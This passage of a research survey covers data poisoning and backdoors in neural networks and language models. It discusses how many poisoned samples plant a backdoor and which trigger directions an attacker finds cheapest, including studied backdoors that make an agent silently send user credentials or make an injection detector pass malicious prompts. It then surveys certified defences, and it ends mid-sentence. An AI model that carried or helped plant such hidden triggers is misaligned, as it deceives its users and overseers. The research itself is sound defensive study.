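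The poisoned CIFAR-10 sample was no longer than the longest clean image, far shorter than the theorem requires. But the trigger was about four times the data radius, which is too long for a real image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, so the trigger's length is at least about 110 if any image in the data is that bright. Two valid images can differ by at most 55, so the attack needs a system that accepts pixel values outside the normal range.

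This helps explain why Hayase and Oh's single optimised image rarely worked on a neural network, which had to recognise a faint trigger on top of an ordinary photograph.

### How far the theorem reaches

All the tested networks are far narrower than the proof assumes. The layer results require a width of at least a constant times $\omega^4/\delta^4$, where $\delta$ is the allowed error in the squared lengths. For data that occupy about ten dimensions, $\omega^4$ is around 100. To keep the error in the cosines below 0.1, $\delta$ must be about 0.0066 even for inputs of length close to 1. The required width is then about 50 billion neurons, up to the constant, while the widest layer in the experiments had 2,048.

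The formulas may still describe narrower networks fairly well. When Giryes and colleagues measured angles in a trained 19-layer image classifier, the angles shrank about as much as the theory predicts. The proof also doesn't depend heavily on angles, since an attacker who assumed the worst possible cosine, 1, in every layer would need a sample only a few times longer.

The requirement that weights move little is more restrictive. It fits lazy training, in which a very wide network's internal features stay almost fixed, and Peinemann and colleagues describe their results as particularly relevant to that setting. Many networks learn new features instead, and Seddik and Seddik show that this changes how strong a trigger must be.

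Real training also takes steps of a finite size. If the kernel stays fixed and the other samples have no effect, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error on the poisoned sample by $1 - \eta K(x_p, x_p)$. When $\eta K(x_p, x_p)$ exceeds 2, the error grows. Since the kernel grows as $r^2$, a sample 100 times as long needs steps 10,000 times smaller. Training on a sample as long as the theorem requires could therefore diverge.

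Most practical networks have biases, and these break the triggering proof. Consider a network with one input and two neurons, the second of which has a bias of −1:

$$f(x) = 2\rho(x) - 3\rho(x - 1).$$

It gives 2 at $x = 1$ but −1 at $x = 4$, so fitting a point no longer guarantees the same label further out in that direction. The biases matter less as the trigger grows, but in this example they have already changed which neurons are active.

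Finally, the attacker needs values for $L$ and $\gamma$. Overestimating $L$ is safe but makes the trigger longer. Multiplying together each layer's largest stretching factor gives a value of $L$ that holds everywhere. For the MNIST network with the theorem's initial weights, this product is about 130, so with $R = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.5$ the trigger would have to be 260 times as long as the poisoned sample.

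### Why the proof doesn't cover transformers

Peinemann and colleagues make no claim about transformers, and two features of the architecture suggest their proof can't apply as it stands. This is an inference from the equations, and nobody has published it as a theorem.

The first obstacle is that someone who poisons a language model's training text can choose tokens but can't make their embeddings 100 times longer. Repeating a token only adds positions to the text. An image transformer accepts continuous pixel values, but their range limits the length of the input vector.

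Layer normalisation is a more basic obstacle because it removes the input vector's length. The vector $(3, 1)$ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation turns it into $(1, -1)$. The vector $(300, 100)$ gives the same result. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) introduced the method in *Layer Normalization* and showed that rescaling a single input leaves the normalised layer's output unchanged. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proves the same property for the version that doesn't subtract the mean. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) concludes that a very large activation in a transformer's feed-forward layers must come from large weights, since the normalised input to those layers has a bounded size.

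If a network gives $ru$ and $u$ the same output for all weights, it also has the same gradient on both. The kernel then satisfies

$$K(x_p, x_p) = K(u,u), \qquad K(x_p, x_i) = K(u, x_i),$$

and $r$ disappears from the training argument. The poisoned sample must outweigh $n$ clean samples without being able to grow. Triggering would be less of a problem if the attacker could add arbitrary vectors, because normalising $x + \alpha x_p$ gives the same result as normalising $x_p + x/\alpha$, and a large $\alpha$ would still swamp the input.

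A transformer might still learn a backdoor from one sample in another way. The attacker can't make the sample more influential by increasing its length, so they would have to reduce how much the clean samples counteract it, for instance by choosing a trigger whose internal features barely overlap with theirs.

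## How the required number of poisoned samples changes with the dataset

Researchers have to train models on poisoned data to find how many poisoned samples it takes to backdoor a transformer, because no theorem gives the number. Their results suggest that it depends heavily on the task and the training method, but surprisingly little on the amount of clean data.

### 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They trained the rest, all from the two smaller sizes, on either half or twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document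 contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller.

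The experiments tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so the threshold could still have grown somewhat with model size. A rise from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest would have produced the same results. Behavior during training is more informative. Models of different sizes began to respond to the trigger after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

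In the main comparison, the models trained on more clean data were also larger. Larger models usually learn from fewer examples, which might have made up for the dilution of the poisoned samples. But the pattern was the same when the model stayed the same size. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

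The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on how they are distributed across training batches. A model updates its weights after each batch of training data. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues continued the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. When they put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack needed more samples in total. With fully poisoned batches, the attack took four batches, or about 4,100 samples, whether the model had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its original training. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data, regardless of how many poisoned samples each update includes. In a realistic attack, poisoned documents would be so sparse that almost every one would fall in a different batch.

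Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor. The backdoors planted during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Other tasks, other thresholds

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to work as a software agent with a backdoor. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the agent did what the user asked but also sent the user's credentials to the attacker, without mentioning it. Across 161 training runs, the researchers used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, but success became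 common from about 1,000.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of examples and almost identical training losses had success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a larger clean dataset doesn't protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. The size of their clean dataset varied only by a factor of four, so their experiment is a weaker test of this than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, which covered a hundredfold range.

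A much simpler task needed far fewer poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained LoRA adapters for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to detect prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a language model. The backdoor made the detector label malicious prompts as harmless if they began with a certain phrase. With 546 clean examples, the backdoor's average success rate over three runs was 31.1% with 15 poisoned examples, 72.8% with 20 and 91.7% with 23.

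This threshold changed with Lelle's setup. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples were enough. In the smaller model, 25 examples usually gave a success rate of 100%, but only 52.8% with an adapter of half the rank and 79.4% with a different trigger phrase. Training ran for 200 updates on 16 examples each, so the model saw every example five or six times, and 23 poisoned examples amounted to about 130 exposures. Because the clean dataset was always the same size, Lelle's results don't show whether the count or the share of poisoned examples matters.

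At the other extreme, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that even 2,500 poisoned documents had little effect. They tried to make agents that run commands on a computer run an attacker's command, poisoning only the pretraining data and then putting the agents through several stages of clean training. With that many poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens and a rare string as the trigger, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote the command for only 1.4% of prompts. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate per attempt was lower still. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, the success rate averaged 10.5% over three runs.

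The trigger and the wording of the documents mattered more than the number of documents. At the higher dose, with documents that described the hidden rule in ordinary prose, the success rate rose from 10.5% to 92.7% when the trigger was a certain kind of file path in the user's request. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent reached only 3.2% with the same trigger and the same share of the data. Success also increased with model size, but Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so they couldn't test the effect of dataset size.

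Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. The later experiments suggest they do, since both agent backdoors were harder to plant than ones that produce gibberish or a wrong label. But the experiments differ in their models, triggers, stages of training and definitions of success, so complexity may not be the only reason.

Attacks on retrieval systems don't belong in this comparison. The attacker plants a passage that the system later looks up and adds to the model's input, but the model doesn't learn from it. Pallakonda and colleagues distinguish these attacks, which leave the weights fixed, from backdoors stored in the weights. Even if one passage is enough to mislead a retrieval system, that doesn't show how many samples an attack through training needs.

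### What the poisoned share still affects

A fixed number of poisoned samples may be enough to plant a backdoor, but the amount of clean data can determine how well the backdoor stays hidden. In the *SilentCall* experiments, 36 of the successful runs had at least as many benign as poisoned examples, and in 31 of them the backdoor activated on at most 2% of untriggered requests. The same was true of only 7 of the 27 successful runs with more poisoned than benign examples. The agent apparently needed enough benign examples to learn when not to send the credentials. An attacker who adds a few hundred documents to a web-scale dataset can easily meet this condition.

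The poisoned share also affects the model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data of language models and measured how much the perplexity on clean text increased. They planted no backdoor. For a poisoned share $\varepsilon$, the relative increase was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^a,$$

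where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that $a$ would normally be 2 if the trained model depended smoothly on $\varepsilon$, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. For any positive exponent, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage to clean performance as the dataset grows. If this law also holds for backdoor documents at much smaller shares, a large dataset helps the attacker avoid notice.

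### A neuron that can learn the trigger

Seddik and Seddik offer a theoretical explanation for why so few poisoned samples can be enough. They studied the linear classifiers described earlier, and also whether a weaker trigger works against a model that learns its own features.

Their data consist of two classes, normally distributed around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the first class, adds the trigger $\alpha v$ to each sample, and gives these samples the label of the second class. The vector $v$ has length 1 and sets the trigger's direction, while $\alpha$ is its strength. If the classes are equally large, the poisoned share of the whole dataset is $\pi/2$. The model is a single neuron with a linear and a quadratic part:

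$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

The sign of $f(x)$ gives the label. Training chooses $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ to minimise the average squared error on unlimited data.

With $\beta = 0$, this is a linear classifier, which represents lazy training. To represent feature learning, Seddik and Seddik point $u$ in the direction that best separates triggered inputs from the noise. The quadratic part then responds weakly to clean inputs and strongly to inputs far along the trigger's direction. Training without poison sets $\beta$ to zero, but poisoned samples make it negative, which turns the quadratic part into a trigger detector that pushes inputs towards the attacker's label.

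Two numbers describe the difficulty of the task:

$$S = \sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu}, \qquad T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

$S$ is the distance from the centre of a class to the midpoint between the classes, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The clean model's accuracy is $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the same units, a trigger of strength $\alpha$ moves an input by $A = \alpha T$. The results below assume that, in these units, the trigger is at right angles to the line joining the class centres, so it does not affect a clean model's predictions.

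### Where the two exponents come from

The trigger's strength counts twice, once in training and once when the attacker uses the backdoor.

In the linear model, the pull of the poisoned samples on the weight in the trigger's direction is proportional to their number and to their distance from the clean data. The model therefore learns a weight proportional to $\pi A$. A triggered test input lies at the same distance $A$, so this weight changes its score by an amount proportional to

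$$\pi A \cdot A = \pi A^2.$$

The strength $A$ needed to produce the same change in score scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If $\pi$ falls by a factor of 100, $A$ must rise by a factor of 10.

The quadratic part works with the square of the distance. Training gives it a curvature $\beta$ proportional to $\pi A^2$. On a triggered test input, the detector multiplies this by another $A^2$, so the score changes by an amount proportional to

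$$\pi A^2 \cdot A^2 = \pi A^4.$$

The required strength now grows as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so a hundredfold drop in $\pi$ requires only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times the strength. For example, with $\pi = 0.01$ and $A = 10$, $\pi A^2$ is 1 but $\pi A^4$ is 100.

These proportions hold only while the poison's influence is small. Once the model fits the poisoned samples well, training has little reason to change the weights further, and the effect levels off. For very small poison fractions and correspondingly strong triggers, Seddik and Seddik prove that the attack success rate approaches

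$$\Phi\Big(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\,q\Big), \qquad q_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\pi A^2}{2 + \pi A^2}, \qquad q_{\text{feature}} = \frac{\pi A^4}{4 + \pi A^4}.$$

Without poison, $q$ is 0 and the success rate is the clean model's error rate. $q$ stays below 1 no matter how strong the trigger is, so both models have the same maximum success rate. Feature learning lets the attacker approach that maximum with a weaker trigger.

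### A worked example

Let $S = 1.5$ and $T = 1$. The clean accuracy is then 93.3%, and the success rate can't exceed 98.5% in this limit. To reach 90%, the expression inside $\Phi$ must equal 1.28:

$$-1.5 + \frac{5.5}{1.5}\,q = 1.28, \qquad \text{so } q \approx 0.759.$$

The two formulas for $q$ give $\pi A^2 \approx 6.29$ for the linear model and $\pi A^4 \approx 12.57$ with feature learning. Since $T = 1$, the trigger strength $\alpha$ equals $A$.

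| Poison fraction $\pi$ | Linear model, $\alpha = \sqrt{6.29/\pi}$ | Feature learning, $\alpha = (12.57/\pi)^{1/4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.1 | 5.95 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 18.8 |

The linear model needs a trigger about 4 times as strong as the feature learner does at the higher fraction and 13 times as strong at the lower one.

The figure of 5.95 is somewhat too low because the formula is exact only in the limit. Seddik and Seddik also derived an exact formula for any poison fraction. At $\pi = 0.01$, it gives a success rate of about 80% for a strength of $\alpha = 5.95$, and reaching 90% takes a strength of about 7.7. The limiting formula is much closer at $\pi = 0.0001$, where a strength of 18.8 achieves about 89%. For the linear model, the limiting formula is accurate at both fractions.

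The analysis also assumes that $u$ already points in the right direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum, depending on the trigger's strength. That is enough for the quadratic part to dominate, which at $\pi = 0.0001$ happens once the overlap exceeds roughly 10%. However, they did this only with a poison fraction of 10% and unlimited data. A network trained on only a handful of poisoned samples might not learn the direction at all.

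### The cheapest direction for a trigger

Both required strengths are proportional to $1/T$, so the attacker wants $T$ to be large. Suppose the data have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, with no correlation between them. Then $T = 1/\sqrt 4 = 0.5$ for a trigger in the first direction and $T = 1/\sqrt{0.25} = 2$ for a trigger in the second. At $\pi = 0.01$, the limiting formula for feature learning gives a required strength of 11.9 in the first direction and 3.0 in the second.

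The attacker should therefore choose a direction in which the data vary little, as Wang, Kundu and colleagues also proved for normally distributed data. Seddik and Seddik write the opposite, that $T$ is large where the data already vary and that a trigger hidden in such noise needs fewer poisoned samples. But their definition of $T$ contains the inverse of $\Sigma$, so $T$ is large, and fewer samples are needed, where the data vary little.

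This mistake also affected their experiments. To imitate a stealthy attacker, they placed the trigger in the direction of greatest variance, where a trigger of a given length is least effective. The exponents don't depend on $T$, so the comparison between linear models and feature learners still makes sense. But an attacker who chose a better direction could use a weaker trigger than their plots suggest.

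### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik compared their formulas with models trained on simulated data and three image datasets: MNIST (3 against 8), Fashion-MNIST (pullovers against coats) and CIFAR-10 (ships against birds). For poison fractions between 0.01 and 0.36, the required strength closely followed the predicted slopes, about −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the quadratic neuron.

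The researchers estimated the mean of each class and the covariance of the images, then trained these models on 10,000 samples drawn from normal distributions with those values, rather than on the images themselves. This checks the mathematics for realistic covariances, but not whether the formulas hold for real images, which are not normally distributed. The poisoned class had about 5,000 samples, so even the lowest fraction tested meant about 50 poisoned samples, and the tests provide little evidence about attacks with only a few.

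One set of results is hard to reconcile with the theory. On MNIST, with a poison fraction of 0.01 and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded on 97% of triggered inputs with feature learning and 15% with the linear model. The feature learner also had higher clean accuracy, 97% compared with 85%. For normal distributions with a shared covariance, a linear classifier is the best possible, so the quadratic part shouldn't raise clean accuracy by 12 points. The two models probably differed in some other way, which may also explain part of the gap in attack success.

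On all four datasets and at every poison fraction, a neural network whose features were free to change during training needed a weaker trigger than one whose features were held almost fixed. This is better evidence that the advantage extends beyond a single quadratic neuron.

### Can the theory explain a constant count?

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of Souly and colleagues' finding, but their formulas don't predict a constant number of poisoned samples. If an attacker adds 50 poisoned samples, the poison fraction is 0.01 in a class of 5,000 samples and 0.0001 in a class of 500,000. For the feature learner, the table above shows that the trigger must then be about three times as strong in the larger class. In general, with a fixed number of poisoned samples among $n$, the required strength grows without limit in both models, as $n^{1/4}$ for the feature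 learner and $n^{1/2}$ for the linear model.

If the trigger's strength is fixed instead, both formulas require a fixed poison fraction. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for every model. The threshold for the smallest model was between 100 and 250 documents. The largest model had about 22 times as much data, so a fixed fraction would have required between 2,200 and 5,500 documents, but 250 were enough.

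Model size could explain some of the difference, since the theory covers only a single neuron. But it can't explain the fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same while the clean data grew a hundredfold.

A better explanation may be that the clean data hardly contain the trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the data vary in every direction, so clean samples always limit how strongly the model can respond to the trigger. As the variance in the trigger's direction shrinks towards zero, $T$ grows without limit, and even a weak trigger works at any poison fraction. Similarly, in the one-poison theorem for linear models, the required length of a poisoned sample in an unused direction doesn't depend on the number of clean samples. A string that almost never occurs in ordinary text may act like an unused direction in a language model, in which case more clean text would do little to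 counteract the poisoned documents.

Experiments on agents give this conjecture mixed support. The backdoor in *SilentCall* used a date as its trigger, and the benign examples also contained dates. As the conjecture predicts, it needed more poisoned examples than Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, a rare string was a much less effective trigger than ordinary file paths. They placed the rare string in text added to an unrelated task, whereas the paths were part of the user's request, so the trigger's rarity was not the only difference. A direct test would keep the task and the number of poisoned documents fixed and vary only how often parts of the trigger occur in the clean data.

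## Learners that one sample cannot control

The one-poison theorem for linear models holds because a long enough sample vector can influence the trained model more than all the clean samples together. A defender can change the training rule so that no single sample has that much influence. Several such rules come with proofs, but most of them reduce accuracy, increase computing time or both.

### Limiting the length of samples

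The simplest rule rejects every training sample longer than a limit $R$. In the theorem by Peinemann and colleagues, a poisoned sample of length $r$ is guaranteed to work if

$$r\,(r - n\tau R) > \frac1C,$$

where $n$ is the number of clean samples and $\tau$ limits their cosines with the poisoned one. If $n\tau$ is at least 1 and $r$ can't exceed $R$, the left side is never positive, so no permitted sample meets the condition. In the earlier example with 1,000 samples and 784 features, $n\tau$ was about 157. To bring it below 1 at the same risk of failure, the data would need about 20 million features.

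The guarantee still holds in unused directions, where any length above $1/\sqrt C$ is enough. But limiting the length of inputs to the finished model restricts the attacker even in these directions. Suppose $C = 1$ and no input may be longer than 5. An input of length 4 can carry a trigger of length at most 3 at right angles to it, because $4^2 + 3^2 = 5^2$. The model's weight in the trigger's direction is at most 1, so the trigger raises the score by at most 3. That can change the label of an input that scores −2.5, but not one that scores −3.5.

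Limiting training samples to the length of the longest legitimate one does not reduce accuracy, but it may not stop the attack. Peinemann and colleagues' poisoned samples already met such a limit on Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons. Applying the same limit to inputs after deployment would have blocked the oversized CIFAR-10 trigger, but not the Spambase trigger, which was short enough to pass.

### Differential privacy

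Differential privacy limits a sample's influence instead of its length. Researchers developed it to keep a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one sample and any set $S$ of models,

$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in S] + \delta.$$

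Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) showed in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that differential privacy also limits poisoning. Suppose an attacker adds one poisoned sample to the clean data, and the backdoor counts as planted if the trigger works for at least 90% of inputs. If training on the clean data produces such a model with probability $p$, then $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private training on the poisoned data does so with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ close to 0 and $p = 1\%$, the probability is at most about 2.7%.

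For more poisoned samples, the defender applies the inequality once per sample. Two samples give $e^{\varepsilon}(e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta) + \delta$, and $k$ samples give

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon}p + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

In the example, the limit rises to 7.4% with two samples, 20% with three and 55% with four. With five it exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the attacker. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 instead, the limit stays below 100% for up to 46 samples, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise in training. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner and found that the attacks succeeded against both once the attacker could poison enough samples. The learners resisted better than the bound guarantees, though a stronger attack might narrow that gap.

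The bound is only useful if $p$ is small. Peinemann and colleagues' triggers can be so large that a clean model's answer to them is mostly a matter of chance. If $p$ is 50%, then $e^{\varepsilon}p$ is above 100%. Applying the definition to the opposite outcome, that the trigger fails, still gives a limit of 82%, which offers a defender little protection.

A common way to train privately is DP-SGD, which shortens every sample's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise at each step. A very long poisoned sample then pulls no harder than an ordinary one. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, and acknowledges that such models still lag behind ordinary ones. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*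 (2026) compares its factual accuracy with that of two other models:

| Model | Average factual score, AI topics | Average factual score, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 27.7% | 39.1% |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma learned from the data mixture of the older Gemma 2. Using private training only for fine-tuning takes less compute, but it does not protect against poison in the pretraining data.

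### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that needs no noise. The defender splits the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every input. A hash function, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each sample to a part. The assignment depends only on the sample, so adding one doesn't move the others to different parts. One added sample therefore changes one model and at most one vote.

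Suppose that 100 models vote 60 to 40. Each poisoned sample can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. After nine such changes the winner still leads by 51 to 49. A tenth makes it 50 to 50, and a fixed rule breaks the tie. In general, the answer can't change as long as the number of added or removed samples is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

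where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the defender checks every rival class this way. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because the old version may have been in one part and the new one in another.

Three models, each trained on a separate third of the data, are enough to keep a single added sample from changing the majority vote on inputs where all three agree. The sample can change only one model's vote, which leaves a majority of two to one. There is no guarantee for inputs on which the models disagree.

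Protecting against many samples requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves each model very little data to learn from. The last column of Levine and Feizi's results shows how many training samples can be added or removed with at least half of the test images still provably classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Training images per part | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
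|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On the harder datasets, more parts made the defence worse in both respects, because weak models rarely agree by a wide margin. The models seem to be weak mainly because each one has too little data. When Levine and Feizi assumed that an attacker could change only labels, every model could learn its features from all the images, and the vote on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts was 90.89% accurate. But that version doesn't cover an attacker who adds a poisoned image. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label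 Poisoning* (2026) improves the guarantee against changed labels by calculating exactly how many a prediction withstands, instead of a lower bound.

Voting has the same weakness against large triggers as differential privacy. The theorem compares two ensembles on the same input, one trained with the poisoned samples and one without. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore notes that the defence protects against backdoors only if the trigger doesn't fool cleanly trained models. The comparison works in both directions, so a user who sees a vote of 60 to 40 on a suspicious input knows that nine or fewer poisoned samples can't have changed the result, even without knowing whether the data were clean.

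### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how many poisoned samples any defence can tolerate. For a particular input, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean samples from which the best learner gets that input right with some fixed probability. They conjecture that a defence trained on $N$ samples can tolerate at most a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned ones. Beyond that, the attacker can make the answer on this input no better than a random guess. They assume the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove samples as well as add them.

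Suppose a learner purely memorises 1,000 unrelated, equally common inputs, each with its own label. It needs about 1,000 samples before it is likely to have seen a given input once. In a dataset of 50,000, that input appears about 50 times, so changing about 50 labels is enough to hide the right answer. This matches $N/n = 50{,}000/1{,}000$.

Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture for this task and for two others. In one of those two, the inputs already form perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to match each group to its label. In the other, each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The proofs exclude learners that ignore the data, such as one that always gives the same answer.

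More generally, suppose two possible data distributions imply different answers for the same input, and their total variation distance is $\Delta$. Telling them apart takes at least about $1/\Delta$ samples. But an attacker can make $N$ samples from one distribution look exactly like $N$ samples from the other by changing $\Delta N$ of them on average. If $\Delta$ is 1%, the learner needs at least about 100 samples, and the attacker has to change 1% of the dataset on average.

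If the conjecture is true, one poisoned sample is impossible to defend against only on inputs that the best learner needs almost the whole dataset to get right. A rare traffic sign with a single training image might be such an input. For most inputs, a defence against one sample should exist. Voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the defender splits the dataset into about $N/n$ parts and uses the most data-efficient learner.

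The conjecture also implies that a large clean dataset should help a well-defended learner. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to compromise a language model barely grew with the amount of clean data, but they used ordinary training, which doesn't limit the influence of rare samples.

Better learners should therefore make better defences. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training the voting models on more varied, automatically altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, and the vote withstood about twice as many poisoned samples. On GTSRB, they needed a quarter to a third as much data, and the vote withstood more than three times as many poisoned samples. The same researchers had already improved the vote in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite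 Aggregation* (2022) by letting the parts of the training data overlap in a fixed pattern. This raised the share of test images with a guarantee by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, with no loss of clean accuracy.

### Guarantees that include the trigger

More recent guarantees assume a limit on the size of the trigger as well as on the number of poisoned samples. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds noise to each input at inference and combines this with either differentially private training or a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. If the data is split into $N$ parts, $R$ poisoned samples can affect at most a fraction $R/N$ of the voting models. For the rest, the proof only has to show that the noise outweighs the trigger. The method works on MNIST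 and CIFAR-10, but certifying a privately trained model requires training many copies of it.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a small random sample of the data and add noise to both the training images and the test image. Most models are therefore trained on few poisoned images or none. They trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In distinguishing the digit 1 from 7, with 2% of the training images poisoned, the method classified more than 45% of test images correctly in a way the attacker provably could not change. An earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

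These guarantees cover only small changes. In the digit test, the attacker could not change labels and could alter each poisoned image and the test image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn one black pixel white. Adding the nine-pixel white square described earlier to a black background changes the image by a distance of 3, so the guarantees don't cover it.

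### Voting with language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied voting to language models that choose which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose a different valid call. The maximum with 500 models is 250, so the models almost all agreed in that case. The ensemble chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

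The ensemble of 500 models took 150 seconds to answer on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the models in parallel would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

Longer outputs are harder to protect because each token depends on the ones before it. In a separate test with 20 parts and human preference data, one poisoned example provably could not change the first token of 86% to 95% of responses, depending on the model. With nine poisoned examples, this was true of only 10% to 46%.

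Voting can help even when the proof gives no guarantee. To make models promote a chosen name, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to put poisoned samples in all 20 parts. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the ensemble. They still list triggered backdoors among the open problems. Each guarantee covers a particular prompt or a fixed set of prompts, so a guarantee for an ordinary prompt doesn't extend to the same prompt with a trigger in it.

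### Certified detection of poisoned samples

A defender can also try to remove the poison before the final training run. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, first train a preliminary model on the suspect data. They then add random noise $\epsilon$ to each sample $x$ many times and measure how much the predicted probabilities change:

$$\Delta P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\big\|\,p(x) - p(x+\epsilon)\,\big\|_\infty.$$

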